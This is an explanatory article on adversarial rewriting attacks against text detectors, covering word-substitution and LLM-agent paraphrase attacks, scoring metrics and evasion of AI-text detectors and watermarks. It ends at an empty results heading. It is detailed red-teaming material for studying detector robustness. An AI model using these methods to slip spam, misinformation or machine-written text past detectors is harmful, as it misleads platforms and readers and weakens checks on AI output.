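# LLM agents that reword text to test LLM-based detectors

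## Detectors, rewriting attacks and LLM agents

A text detector is a program that assigns text to a class, such as spam, hateful, false or machine-written. Email providers, social networks and fact-checkers rely on detectors because they receive far more text than people could read. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, now do part of this work, and researchers have begun to test these LLM-based detectors by attacking them with other LLMs. The attacking model must reword a text, repeatedly if necessary, until the detector misclassifies it, without changing the text's meaning. Such tests are still fairly new, at least in the study of false information. In their survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) found comparatively little research on LLMs as the weak point of a detection system, though the amount is rising.

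### Three designs of detector

Formally, a detector is a function $f$ that takes a text $x$ and returns a label $f(x)$. Detectors vary a good deal in how they compute this label.

A fine-tuned classifier is a general language model that its developers have trained further on labelled examples, often many thousands. Its final layer gives each new text a probability for every class, and the most probable class becomes the label. For years the standard choice was BERT, a Google model from 2018 whose common version has 110 million parameters. Researchers now fine-tune much larger models in the same way, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 2024. These classifiers learn whatever separates the classes in their training data, which can be fairly shallow. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, observed that only some keywords in a sentence have much influence on the prediction.

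Other developers use a general-purpose LLM without training it for the task. They give it the text with an instruction ("is this message spam?"), and a few lines of code map its plain-language reply to a label. This is called a zero-shot classifier because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked zero-shot detectors for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, built on the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

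For factual claims, both designs can rely only on the wording and what the model remembers. A multi-stage detector therefore searches for evidence first, then has a language model compare the claim with the results. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, point out that this gives an attacker two places to cause a failure. A reworded claim may retrieve the wrong pages, or it may retrieve the right ones but not match them closely enough. The attacker sees only the final verdict, so it cannot tell which of these happened.

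### Adversarial examples

A text altered so that a detector gets it wrong, although its meaning is supposed to be unchanged, is an adversarial example. The idea is older than language models. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates early instances of such attacks to 1988, and in 2004 researchers showed that adversarial examples existed for the simple classifiers used in spam filters. Most of the later theory came from image recognition, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye. Text offers nothing comparable, since any changed word is a visible change. Jin and colleagues therefore put the burden on meaning. For a detector $F$ and an original text $X$, they require of the altered text that

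$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is an automatic estimate of how similar the two texts are and $\epsilon$ is a minimum that the attacker chooses. They also want the result to be fluent and want human readers to give it the same label as before. The formula enforces neither wish.

One of their examples comes from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and a small neural network trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones changed its label. This is word substitution, since only three words differ and the sentence structure is the same. A rephrasing expresses the same thought in a new sentence. It might say that nobody in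 the film resembles a real person, because the plot keeps putting them in positions no one could believe. This version changes the grammar and nearly every word but keeps the verdict on the film.

Even the three-word version changes the meaning slightly, because "contrived" is a complaint and "engineered" is hardly one. It is therefore arguable whether the network made a mistake there. Human judges gave altered reviews the same label as the originals in 92% of cases, so most of the substitutions were harmless, but some of any attack's successes will be texts whose meaning changed. Rephrasing is more likely to change the meaning than replacing individual words.

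### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, became the standard baseline for word substitution. It can attack a detector without knowledge of its internals, but the detector must return its confidence in each class.

The attack first finds out which words matter. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. With $F_Y(X)$ for the target's confidence in the correct label $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ for the text without the word $w$, the importance of $w$ is

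$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for the new label to that word's importance score. It then sorts the words by importance and removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would make the text ungrammatical.

Starting from the top of the list, the attack looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms for each word in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate neural model. It then tests the remaining candidates on the target. If any candidate flips the label, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the target's confidence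 most and moves on to the next word, so that small losses of confidence add up.

TextFooler cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB film reviews, which averaged about 215 words, while changing 6.1% of the words. Most of the effect comes from ranking words by importance to choose which ones to replace. On a set of shorter reviews, TextFooler brought BERT down to 11.5% accuracy, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT still got 68.3% right. In their test on fake news, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. They found it easy to make a genuine article look fake to the detector but much harder to make a fake one look genuine, which is what a disinformation campaign needs.

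TextFooler takes its replacements from a synonym table, which has no information about the surrounding sentence, so it produced "One man testify the ransom money to the other", with "testify" in place of "shows". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its replacements from a language model instead. It measures each word's importance much as TextFooler does, but replaces the word with a blank instead of deleting it. It then runs the full sentence once through an ordinary BERT, which proposes likely words for every position in context. The attack tries these proposals on the most important words in turn, again keeping whatever lowers the target's confidence. On IMDB reviews, it reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words.

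A model trained to fill blanks will propose words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, such as "dog" for "cat" or "bad" for "good". Li and colleagues filter out antonyms for sentiment tasks, where such swaps would matter most, and discard results that fall below a similarity threshold.

Both attacks submit many queries to the target. The ranking alone takes one query per word, and each candidate replacement that passes the filters takes another. TextFooler averaged 166 queries on 20-word reviews, 1,134 on the IMDB reviews and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. BERT-Attack needed fewer, 454 for the IMDB reviews and 1,558 for the articles, but that many are still conspicuous if they all come from one account.

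### What the attacker sees, and how often

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data, and can compute directly which changes would do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the output. Gray-box attacks lie in between, as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Attacks on LLM-based detectors are mostly black-box, and much depends on whether the attacker sees the target's confidence for each class (score feedback) or only its decision (label-only feedback).

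When a detector returns only a label, an attacker can't rank words by importance by deleting them one at a time. Suppose a spam filter is 97% confident about a message, and deleting the word "prize" would lower that to 88%. An attacker who sees the scores learns that "prize" matters, but one who sees only the label gets "spam" back for this and nearly every other deletion, so all the words look equally unimportant. Many services don't show scores, and *TextDecepter* (2020), an early attack built for this situation, points out that operators can easily hide them.

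Word substitution can still work, but it needs a different search method. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a search that starts with a version of the text altered so heavily that the target already misclassifies it. The search moves this version back towards the original until it is near the point where the label would flip again. It then evolves a population of variants, looking for the one most similar to the original that still gets the wrong label.

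Later attacks of this family have succeeded against LLMs. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, ran three label-only word attacks in sequence, each taking over where the previous one had failed. The attacks shared a budget of 1,000 queries per text and could change at most a tenth of the words. Depending on the dataset, they flipped the labels of 41% to 64% of the texts that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 had classified correctly, and 40% to 60% when the same model was only prompted. The tasks were sentiment and topic classification, not spam or hate speech, so the figures are weak evidence about any real detector. The results for single attacks are more useful because they suggest that an attack's success against fine-tuned classifiers is a poor guide to its success against a prompted LLM. On short film reviews, HQAAttack succeeded 37.5% of the time against the fine-tuned model and 18.5% against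 the prompted one, while LimeAttack succeeded 22.9% and 47.2% of the time, respectively.

A thousand queries is also generous. Commercial services limit how often a customer may call them and charge for each call, so Bethany and colleagues set a query budget, the number of times the attacker may submit a text to the target, of ten. TextFooler could not finish ranking the words of a 20-word sentence within that budget. With so few queries, an attacker cannot lower the target's confidence score gradually by trial and error, and every submission has to be a good guess already. This is the main argument for using an LLM as the attacker, because it has learned many ways of saying the same thing and changes vocabulary, structure and tone together in one rephrasing.

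At the extreme, *Q-FAKER* (2025) never queries the target. It works on a substitute model, trained on different data from the target's, and makes a single attempt with a single sentence. Such an attack depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. With word substitution, transfer can be weak. When Jin and colleagues gave IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to two older kinds of network, those networks misclassified about 15% of them, compared with roughly 10% of unaltered reviews.

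Real attackers may not use methods this elaborate. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector that analyses images of web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without running any optimisation.

### Red teaming, and dividing the work among agents

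Red teaming a detector means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace the term to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended. They compare an ordinary benchmark to the routine tests a programmer reruns after every change, and red teaming to hunting for new bugs and writing tests for them. A spam filter can score well on a fixed set of messages and still miss messages that someone has rewritten to evade it.

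Language models took over some red-teaming work from people a few years ago. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model writes test questions, a target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Attacks on detectors use the same setup, but the failure they look for is a wrong label rather than harmful text. The attacker must also preserve the meaning of the original text when rewriting it.

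In most recent attacks, the attacking side is a loop of agents. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reserve the word "agent" for a system in which an LLM plans, uses tools, observes the results and adapts. The agents in rewriting attacks are often simpler, consisting of a language model with a role, instructions, and feedback from the previous round. One agent rewrites the text, and another checks whether it still means the same as the original. The new version then goes to the target detector. If the label does not change, a third agent works out which features of the text might have led to that label and revises the writer's instructions for the next round. Running the agents costs the attacker money, but only submissions to the target count against the query budget.

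When the target returns only a label, the diagnosing agent has to guess a plausible reason why a message was called spam from its own reading of the message. The guess is likely to be better when the agent and the target use the same model, as in Sultana and colleagues' main experiments. They also ran a version in which GPT-4o attacked Llama-3-70B.

The separate roles in these attacks are often played by one model under different prompts. Bethany and colleagues use GPT-4o for both agents and for one of the checks on meaning. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, found that this is the norm in multi-agent systems generally. They also had a single model play all the roles in turn within one conversation, and it did as well as the separate agents at lower cost on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning tasks. They did not test attacks on detectors,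 but their result is a reason to credit an attack's success to the feedback and the division into steps before crediting it to the number of agents.

When GPT-4o both rewrites a text and checks the result, the checker may miss changes in meaning made during rewriting, such as a dropped qualification. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add two similarity measures built on other models as a safeguard.

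## How an attack is scored

Counting how often an attack changes the target's label is easy, although papers do it in different ways. Measuring whether the reworded text keeps its meaning is much harder, and the usual automatic estimates have been badly wrong in some of the cases where they matter most.

### Attack success rate

Suppose a detector classifies $C$ out of $N$ texts correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify $S$ of those $C$. The attack success rate is usually

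$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{S}{C}.$$

Some papers divide by $N$ instead. *TextDecepter*, for example, defines the success rate as the target's accuracy before the attack minus its accuracy afterwards, which equals $S/N$. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) attacks only texts that the target had classified correctly, so the choice of denominator doesn't matter.

An attack's success rate can be calculated over all texts or only over the texts the detector first got right. The choice makes little difference for an accurate detector. TextFooler's result against BERT on IMDB reviews works out to 77% over all texts, or 85% over the texts BERT first got right. The choice matters more for a weak detector. If a detector gets only 600 of 1,000 texts right and an attack flips 300 of them, the success rate is 30% over all texts or 50% over the 600. Dividing by all texts makes a weak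 detector look robust, because the 400 texts it already got wrong count as failed attacks.

An attack's success rate can be calculated over only the texts the target first classified correctly or over all texts, but neither rate is very informative when there are very few texts. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) includes a demonstration in which the target classified nine of ten sentences correctly and the attack flipped all nine. The paper reports a success rate of 100%, which would be 90% over all ten sentences.

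### Attempts, queries and money

The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets per text. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. One method had a reported success rate of 89% against Llama 2, a 2023 model, and an older method had 31%. But the newer method drew 392 responses per request and put forward the most promising one, whereas the older method drew a single response. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

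$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 392 attempts, that is 98%.

A rewriting attack can succeed just by making many attempts. If a single rewrite fools the target 10% of the time, ten independent rewrites have a 65% chance of at least one success, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any attack that gets many attempts with simply repeating the original request. They sent Llama 2 each unaltered harmful request 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and their automatic judge found at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. For a prompted detector, the equivalent control is to resubmit the original text as often as the attacker submits rewrites, since the label may change by chance.

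Most papers report the average number of queries per text, but not always over the same texts. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) averages over only the adversarial examples its attack produced. This leaves out the failures, which tend to take many queries because the attack continues until it runs out of changes to test. A strict limit on queries is easier to interpret. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, allow 50 queries per text because they estimate that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day.

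The query count also leaves out the cost of running the attacker's own agents. If an attack costs $c$ per text attempted and a share $m$ of its successes keep their meaning, the cost per usable text is

$$\frac{c}{\mathrm{ASR}\times m}.$$

At two cents per text, a 40% success rate and half of the successes usable, each usable text costs ten cents.

### False negatives at a fixed false positive rate

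A spam message that gets through a filter is a false negative, and a harmless message that the filter blocks is a false positive. Attackers mostly want false negatives, but a success rate that counts every wrong label includes both. In TextFooler's result on fake news, for example, the easy flips were false positives, in which the label changed from genuine to fake.

Many detectors give each text a score and flag the text if its score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. With a higher threshold, a detector flags fewer harmless texts but misses more harmful ones. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often fix the false positive rate first. They choose the threshold at which each detector flags 1% of harmless texts, then measure the share of harmful texts it catches. This share is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and the share it misses is the false negative rate.

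The false positive rate has to be low because harmless texts usually far outnumber harmful ones. Take 100,000 messages of which 1,000 are spam. A filter with a 1% false positive rate blocks 990 harmless messages. If it also catches 900 of the spam messages, fewer than half of its alarms are correct. Now suppose an attacker rewrites all the spam and succeeds with half of the messages that the filter used to catch. Provided that the missed messages stay missed, the true positive rate falls to

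$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{after}} = \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{before}}\times(1-\mathrm{ASR}) = 0.9\times 0.5 = 0.45.$$

The filter then catches 450 spam messages and still blocks 990 harmless ones. Its operator could lower the threshold to catch more spam, but the filter would also block more harmless messages. A prompted LLM that answers only "spam" or "not spam" has no threshold to adjust. To compare it fairly with a fine-tuned classifier, researchers would have to measure the LLM's false positive rate and set the classifier's threshold to give the same rate.

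### The BODEGA score

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA for attacks on misinformation detectors. It has four tasks: recognising articles from highly partisan news sources, propaganda techniques in single sentences, claims that contradict a passage of evidence, and rumours in Twitter threads. Each comes with about 400 texts to attack. For an original text $x_i$ and its altered version $x_i^*$, the BODEGA score is

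$$\mathrm{BODEGA}(x_i, x_i^*) = \mathrm{Con}(x_i, x_i^*)\times\mathrm{Sem}(x_i, x_i^*)\times\mathrm{Char}(x_i, x_i^*).$$

$\mathrm{Con}$ is 1 if the target's label changed and 0 if it did not. $\mathrm{Sem}$ is an estimate of semantic similarity between 0 and 1 from a neural model called BLEURT. In longer texts, BODEGA pairs each sentence with its closest counterpart in the other version and averages the results. $\mathrm{Char}$ measures how similar the two texts look as strings of characters. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other:

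$$\mathrm{Char}(a,b) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

Changing "homes" to "houses" takes two character edits, replacing "m" with "u" and inserting an "s" after it. If the longer version of the sentence has 100 characters, the character score is 0.98.

The score for a whole attack is the average of the scores for all the texts, with a zero for each text whose label did not change. If an attack on four texts flips two labels, one with a light edit and the other with a heavy rewrite, its score is the sum of those two texts' scores divided by four.

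| Text | Label changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 1 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Heavy rewrite | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Failed attack | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| Failed attack | 0 | any | any | 0 |

If the target had classified all four correctly at first, the success rate is 50%. The BODEGA score is $(0.7544+0.20+0+0)/4 \approx 0.24$, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the light edit.

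The share of decisions an attack changes and its BODEGA score can rank attacks in opposite orders. SCPN, a paraphrasing model from 2018, changed 82% of decisions on partisan news with only about 12 queries per article. Its BODEGA score was 0.00 because its output had almost nothing in common with the original article (semantic similarity 0.09, character similarity 0.02). DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters, changed only 33% of decisions on the same task but scored 0.25. A low score can therefore come from a few very good adversarial examples or from many bad ones, and readers need the separate components to tell which.

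BODEGA's basic setting counts any change of label, including one that corrects a mistake by the detector. Its targeted setting attacks only texts that the detector had already identified correctly as non-credible, so every success is a false negative. In this setting, Przybyła and colleagues attacked fine-tuned versions of BERT and of Gemma, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma with 7 billion parameters and 0.41 against BERT, although Gemma was the more accurate detector. On partisan news, the best attack scored 0.31 against Gemma and 0.57 against BERT.

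The character score suits attacks that swap letters, but it penalises rephrasing. A faithful paraphrase with a semantic similarity of 0.90 and a character similarity of 0.40 scores 0.36, less than half the light edit's score in the table. An LLM that rewrites whole sentences can therefore do what its operator wants and still score poorly.

### Estimating similarity of meaning

The simplest neural method is embedding similarity. A model called a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. The similarity of two embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}/(\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|)$. This takes little compute, but because a single vector represents the whole text, changing one word may hardly change the vector.

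BERTScore compares the texts token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. It comes from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, who wanted a replacement for BLEU, an older measure of translation quality that counts shared words and phrases. Compared with "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence, then matches it to the most similar token in the other text. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the token vectors of the original $x$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ for those of the rewrite $\hat{x}$, all scaled to length 1,

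$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The recall $R$ drops when the rewrite leaves something out, and the precision $P$ drops when it adds something. Both are averages, so a missing "not" in a thirty-word sentence counts as only one poor match among thirty, even though it can reverse the meaning.

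BLEURT learns from human ratings. To build it, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by having BERT fill in blanks, translating passages into another language and back, and dropping words. They trained a BERT model to predict several properties of each pair, including its BERTScore and whether one text contradicts the other, and then trained it further on people's ratings of machine translations. On translations from 2017, BLEURT's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. It should therefore detect some small edits that reverse a meaning. But the translations it was trained on weren't made to fool it, and an attack that tries hundreds of variants may well find some that it scores wrongly.

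### Thresholds and LLM graders

Many attack papers use similarity as a pass-or-fail test, like the minimum $\epsilon$ in Jin and colleagues' definition, and count only the rewrites that pass. In the example with four texts, a minimum semantic similarity of 0.8 gives a success rate of 25%, and a minimum of 0.35 gives 50%. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge altered texts, then raised the minimums for two word-substitution attacks to match these judgements. With the higher minimums and a stricter grammar check, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

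BODEGA sets no minimum similarity score, on the grounds that there is no good way to choose one. It is unclear, for example, how many words an attacker can change in a news article before it stops being credible. Multiplying the scores avoids this decision, but it gives partial credit to rewrites that are useless in practice, such as a claim whose meaning has changed. A threshold better reflects what an attacker needs, provided that someone has checked it against human judgement for the kind of text in question.

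The newer alternative is to ask an LLM whether both texts mean the same, as Sultana and colleagues do in their attack. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), LLM graders often agree with people better than older measures do, but they are slower, cost more and sometimes disagree with experts. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small 2025 model, with those of two people on 150 reworded texts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and one person and 0.64 between the model and the other. It was 0.63 between the two people, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

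Even a fairly good grader can distort a result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for automatic judges in general. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the judge will on average report

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where the two rates now belong to the judge. Suppose that 40% of an attack's rewrites keep their meaning, and that the grader accepts 95% of these but also 30% of the others. It will report 56%. The grader's errors may also differ from one attack to the next, so using the same grader for both does not guarantee a fair comparison.

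### Checks on whether meaning survives

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined the replacement words in 4,140 adversarial examples that an attack called PWWS had made against a BERT news-topic classifier. PWWS gets its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists them separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores which sense the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", a valid replacement for "recommend" is "commend", but not "urge", which WordNet lists for the sense in which a travel agent recommends staying at home.

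PWWS replaced 26,600 words, but only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense of the word, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word, which usually broke the grammar. This makes the attack's 57% success rate much less impressive. Other methods did no better. The 30 candidates for a word included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense when they came from the kind of word-vector table that TextFooler uses, and 0.08 or 0.14 when they came from BERT, depending on how it was queried.

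The filters that attacks use to remove bad candidates can miss changes in meaning and grammatical errors. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a text with random common words, the average embedding similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put more than four verbs per text into the wrong form, a grammar checker found about one error per text.

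WordNet is a strict standard, and a program chose each word's sense, so some of the "wrong" replacements probably read well enough. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people labelled reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were original, and others had been altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. People gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original. But they also disagreed with the official label for 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks probably account for about 17 percentage points. Reviews altered by TextFooler showed no clear difference from unaltered ones in how people labelled them. For BAE and CLARE, which take replacements from language models, people matched the official label only 55% of the time, close to guessing.

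Changing one word may make a factual claim false, whereas a review can contain several badly chosen synonyms and still be recognisably positive. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples from each BODEGA task, all made by BERT-Attack against a small neural network, and found that 82.5% had kept their meaning well enough for the label to still be correct. In fact-checking, 5 of the 20 had not. In one of them, the attack had changed "1986 film" to "1987 film", which made a true claim false.

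This weakness decided the outcome of InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition that used the BODEGA score. Six teams attacked three detectors on the four BODEGA tasks and a fifth about COVID-19 misinformation (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). None of the detectors was an LLM in today's sense. The hardest to attack was RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, with extra training on adversarial examples. The organisers sampled 100 successful examples per team from the attacks on RoBERTa's fact-checking. One organiser and one participant judged each pair of original and altered texts, and another organiser settled disagreements.

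| Team | Average BODEGA score, all tests | Labels changed, fact-checking | Semantic score, fact-checking | Meaning kept, human judges | Labels changed with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
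| SINAI | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

The last column multiplies the share of labels changed by the share of examples whose meaning survived. It is a rough version of the "real" success rate that *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) derives from human ratings. The two leading teams rank last by this measure. OpenFact stated in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) that it aimed to maximise the BODEGA score, and its attack often did so by changing dates and places.

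BLEURT explains only part of the reversal, because the BODEGA score also rewards changed labels, while the judges saw only successful examples. The semantic scores are better evidence about BLEURT. TextTrojaners' BLEURT score was only slightly lower than SINAI's (0.84 versus 0.89), but the judges found that 7% of TextTrojaners' examples had kept their meaning, compared with 99% of SINAI's.

The organisers chose fact-checking because they expected automatic measures to struggle there, so the gap is probably smaller on other tasks. SINAI's result also has little to do with rewording, because its method replaces letters with lookalikes, such as "l" with "1". This leaves the meaning intact but may make a reader suspicious, and nobody scored how suspicious the text looked. The judges' initial agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.52), but that can hardly explain a difference between 7% and 99%.

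None of the six teams relied on an LLM to rephrase whole passages. TurQUaz tried this with Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of open models, but got better results by searching over character changes. The competition therefore tested the scores mainly on substituted words and characters. LLM rephrasings may fail differently, for instance by softening a claim or dropping a condition, and BLEURT's record on single changed words gives little reason to trust it to catch such failures. Przybyła and colleagues cited the competition's results as their reason for having people also judge the output of TREPAT, which uses LLM rephrasings.

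## Word substitution and paraphrase against detectors of AI-written text

Schools, publishers and platforms use detectors to find text written by chatbots. An attack on a detector succeeds when the detector classifies AI-written text as human-written. In *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the three main kinds of detector with wording supplied by another language model. Their texts came from GPT-2-XL (2019), LLaMA-65B (2023) and the GPT-3.5 model behind the early ChatGPT. The results are therefore dated, but later attacks build on the method.

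They required the target detector to cover the attacking model too, whereas earlier attacks paraphrased AI text with a separate model that no detector covered. If developers put detectable patterns into the output of every strong model, a paraphrase would carry the paraphrasing model's own pattern. An attacker who takes only isolated words from a model mostly avoids this problem.

### How the detectors decide

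Classifiers such as OpenAI's AI Text Classifier learn from texts labelled as human-written or AI-written. In *Stumbling Blocks*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) think these classifiers rely largely on stock phrases and typical sentence structures. Substituting a word in the middle of a stock phrase breaks the pattern.

A likelihood-based detector needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model and looks at how probable the model finds each word. Language models write by choosing probable words, so their texts tend to score higher than human ones. DetectGPT, from 2023, compares the text $x$ with $n$ versions $\tilde{x}_i$ in which another model has refilled random gaps:

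$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(\tilde{x}_i).$$

AI text usually sits near a peak of probability, so refilling the gaps makes it less probable and $d$ is large. For human text, $d$ is closer to zero. An attacker who swaps a predictable word for a less predictable synonym lowers $\log p(x)$ directly, and a few such swaps can move the text away from the peak.

Watermark detection requires the cooperation of the model's developer. In the scheme from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, each token seeds a random division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount $\delta$ before the model picks the next one. Readers don't notice the preference, but anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$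 of the vocabulary is green, a text of $T$ tokens with $G$ green ones scores

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Human text scores around zero. A replacement word is green only by chance, and it also seeds the next list, so it can turn the following token red as well.

Changing tokens hides a watermark more easily when the text is short or the watermark is weak. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider 1,000 tokens that are all green, with $\gamma=0.5$. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, which leaves $z\approx 6.3$. This is well above 4, a threshold that only about 3 in 100,000 human texts would exceed. If a weaker watermark makes 68 of 100 tokens green, however, $z=3.6$, and turning ten of them red lowers $z$ to 1.6. A detector with a 1% false positive rate, which needs a $z$ of about 2.3, would then miss the text.

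### Random replacement and evolutionary search

In the first attack by Shi and colleagues, the attacking model gives each replaceable word up to ten substitutes that fit the context. The attack changes at most 20% of the words, excluding function words and proper nouns, which comes to about seven tokens per text. The simple version picks words and substitutes at random, without querying the detector. Against a watermark, the attack picks the positions where a small language model is least certain of the next token, because the watermark's preference for green tokens has the most influence there.

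The stronger version needs the detector's scores. It uses an evolutionary search from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, starting with ten copies of the text that each have different random replacements. In each generation, the program submits all ten to the detector and records the probability of AI authorship for each. It keeps the copy with the lowest probability unchanged. To replace the other nine, it draws pairs of parents, favouring those with low scores, and builds each child by taking every word from one parent or the other at random. If one parent has "results" for "findings" and the other has "inspiring" for "exciting", their child may inherit both changes. The program then makes one more replacement in each child, which can introduce words that neither parent had. Shi and colleagues allowed 70 queries per text, enough to score seven generations of ten copies.

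Combining partial successes already showed a clear benefit in 2018. On film reviews, the original search, which combined them, flipped 97% of labels, while a version that only added one replacement after another flipped 52%.

### A search for an instruction

The second attack changes the prompt rather than the finished text. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to imitate the style of a reference passage, then searched for the combination of instruction and passage that best fooled OpenAI's classifier. In each of five rounds, the program first varied the passage, using the five ChatGPT outputs that the classifier had rated most human, and then tried five rewordings of the instruction. It tested every combination on 50 training prompts and kept the best.

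That adds up to about 2,500 detector queries, but the winning instruction then works on new prompts without any more. ChatGPT sometimes copied from the reference passage, so the program discarded any combination that caused too much overlap. The resulting text has to answer the prompt but need not mean the same as the original answer, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

### Results for each kind of detector

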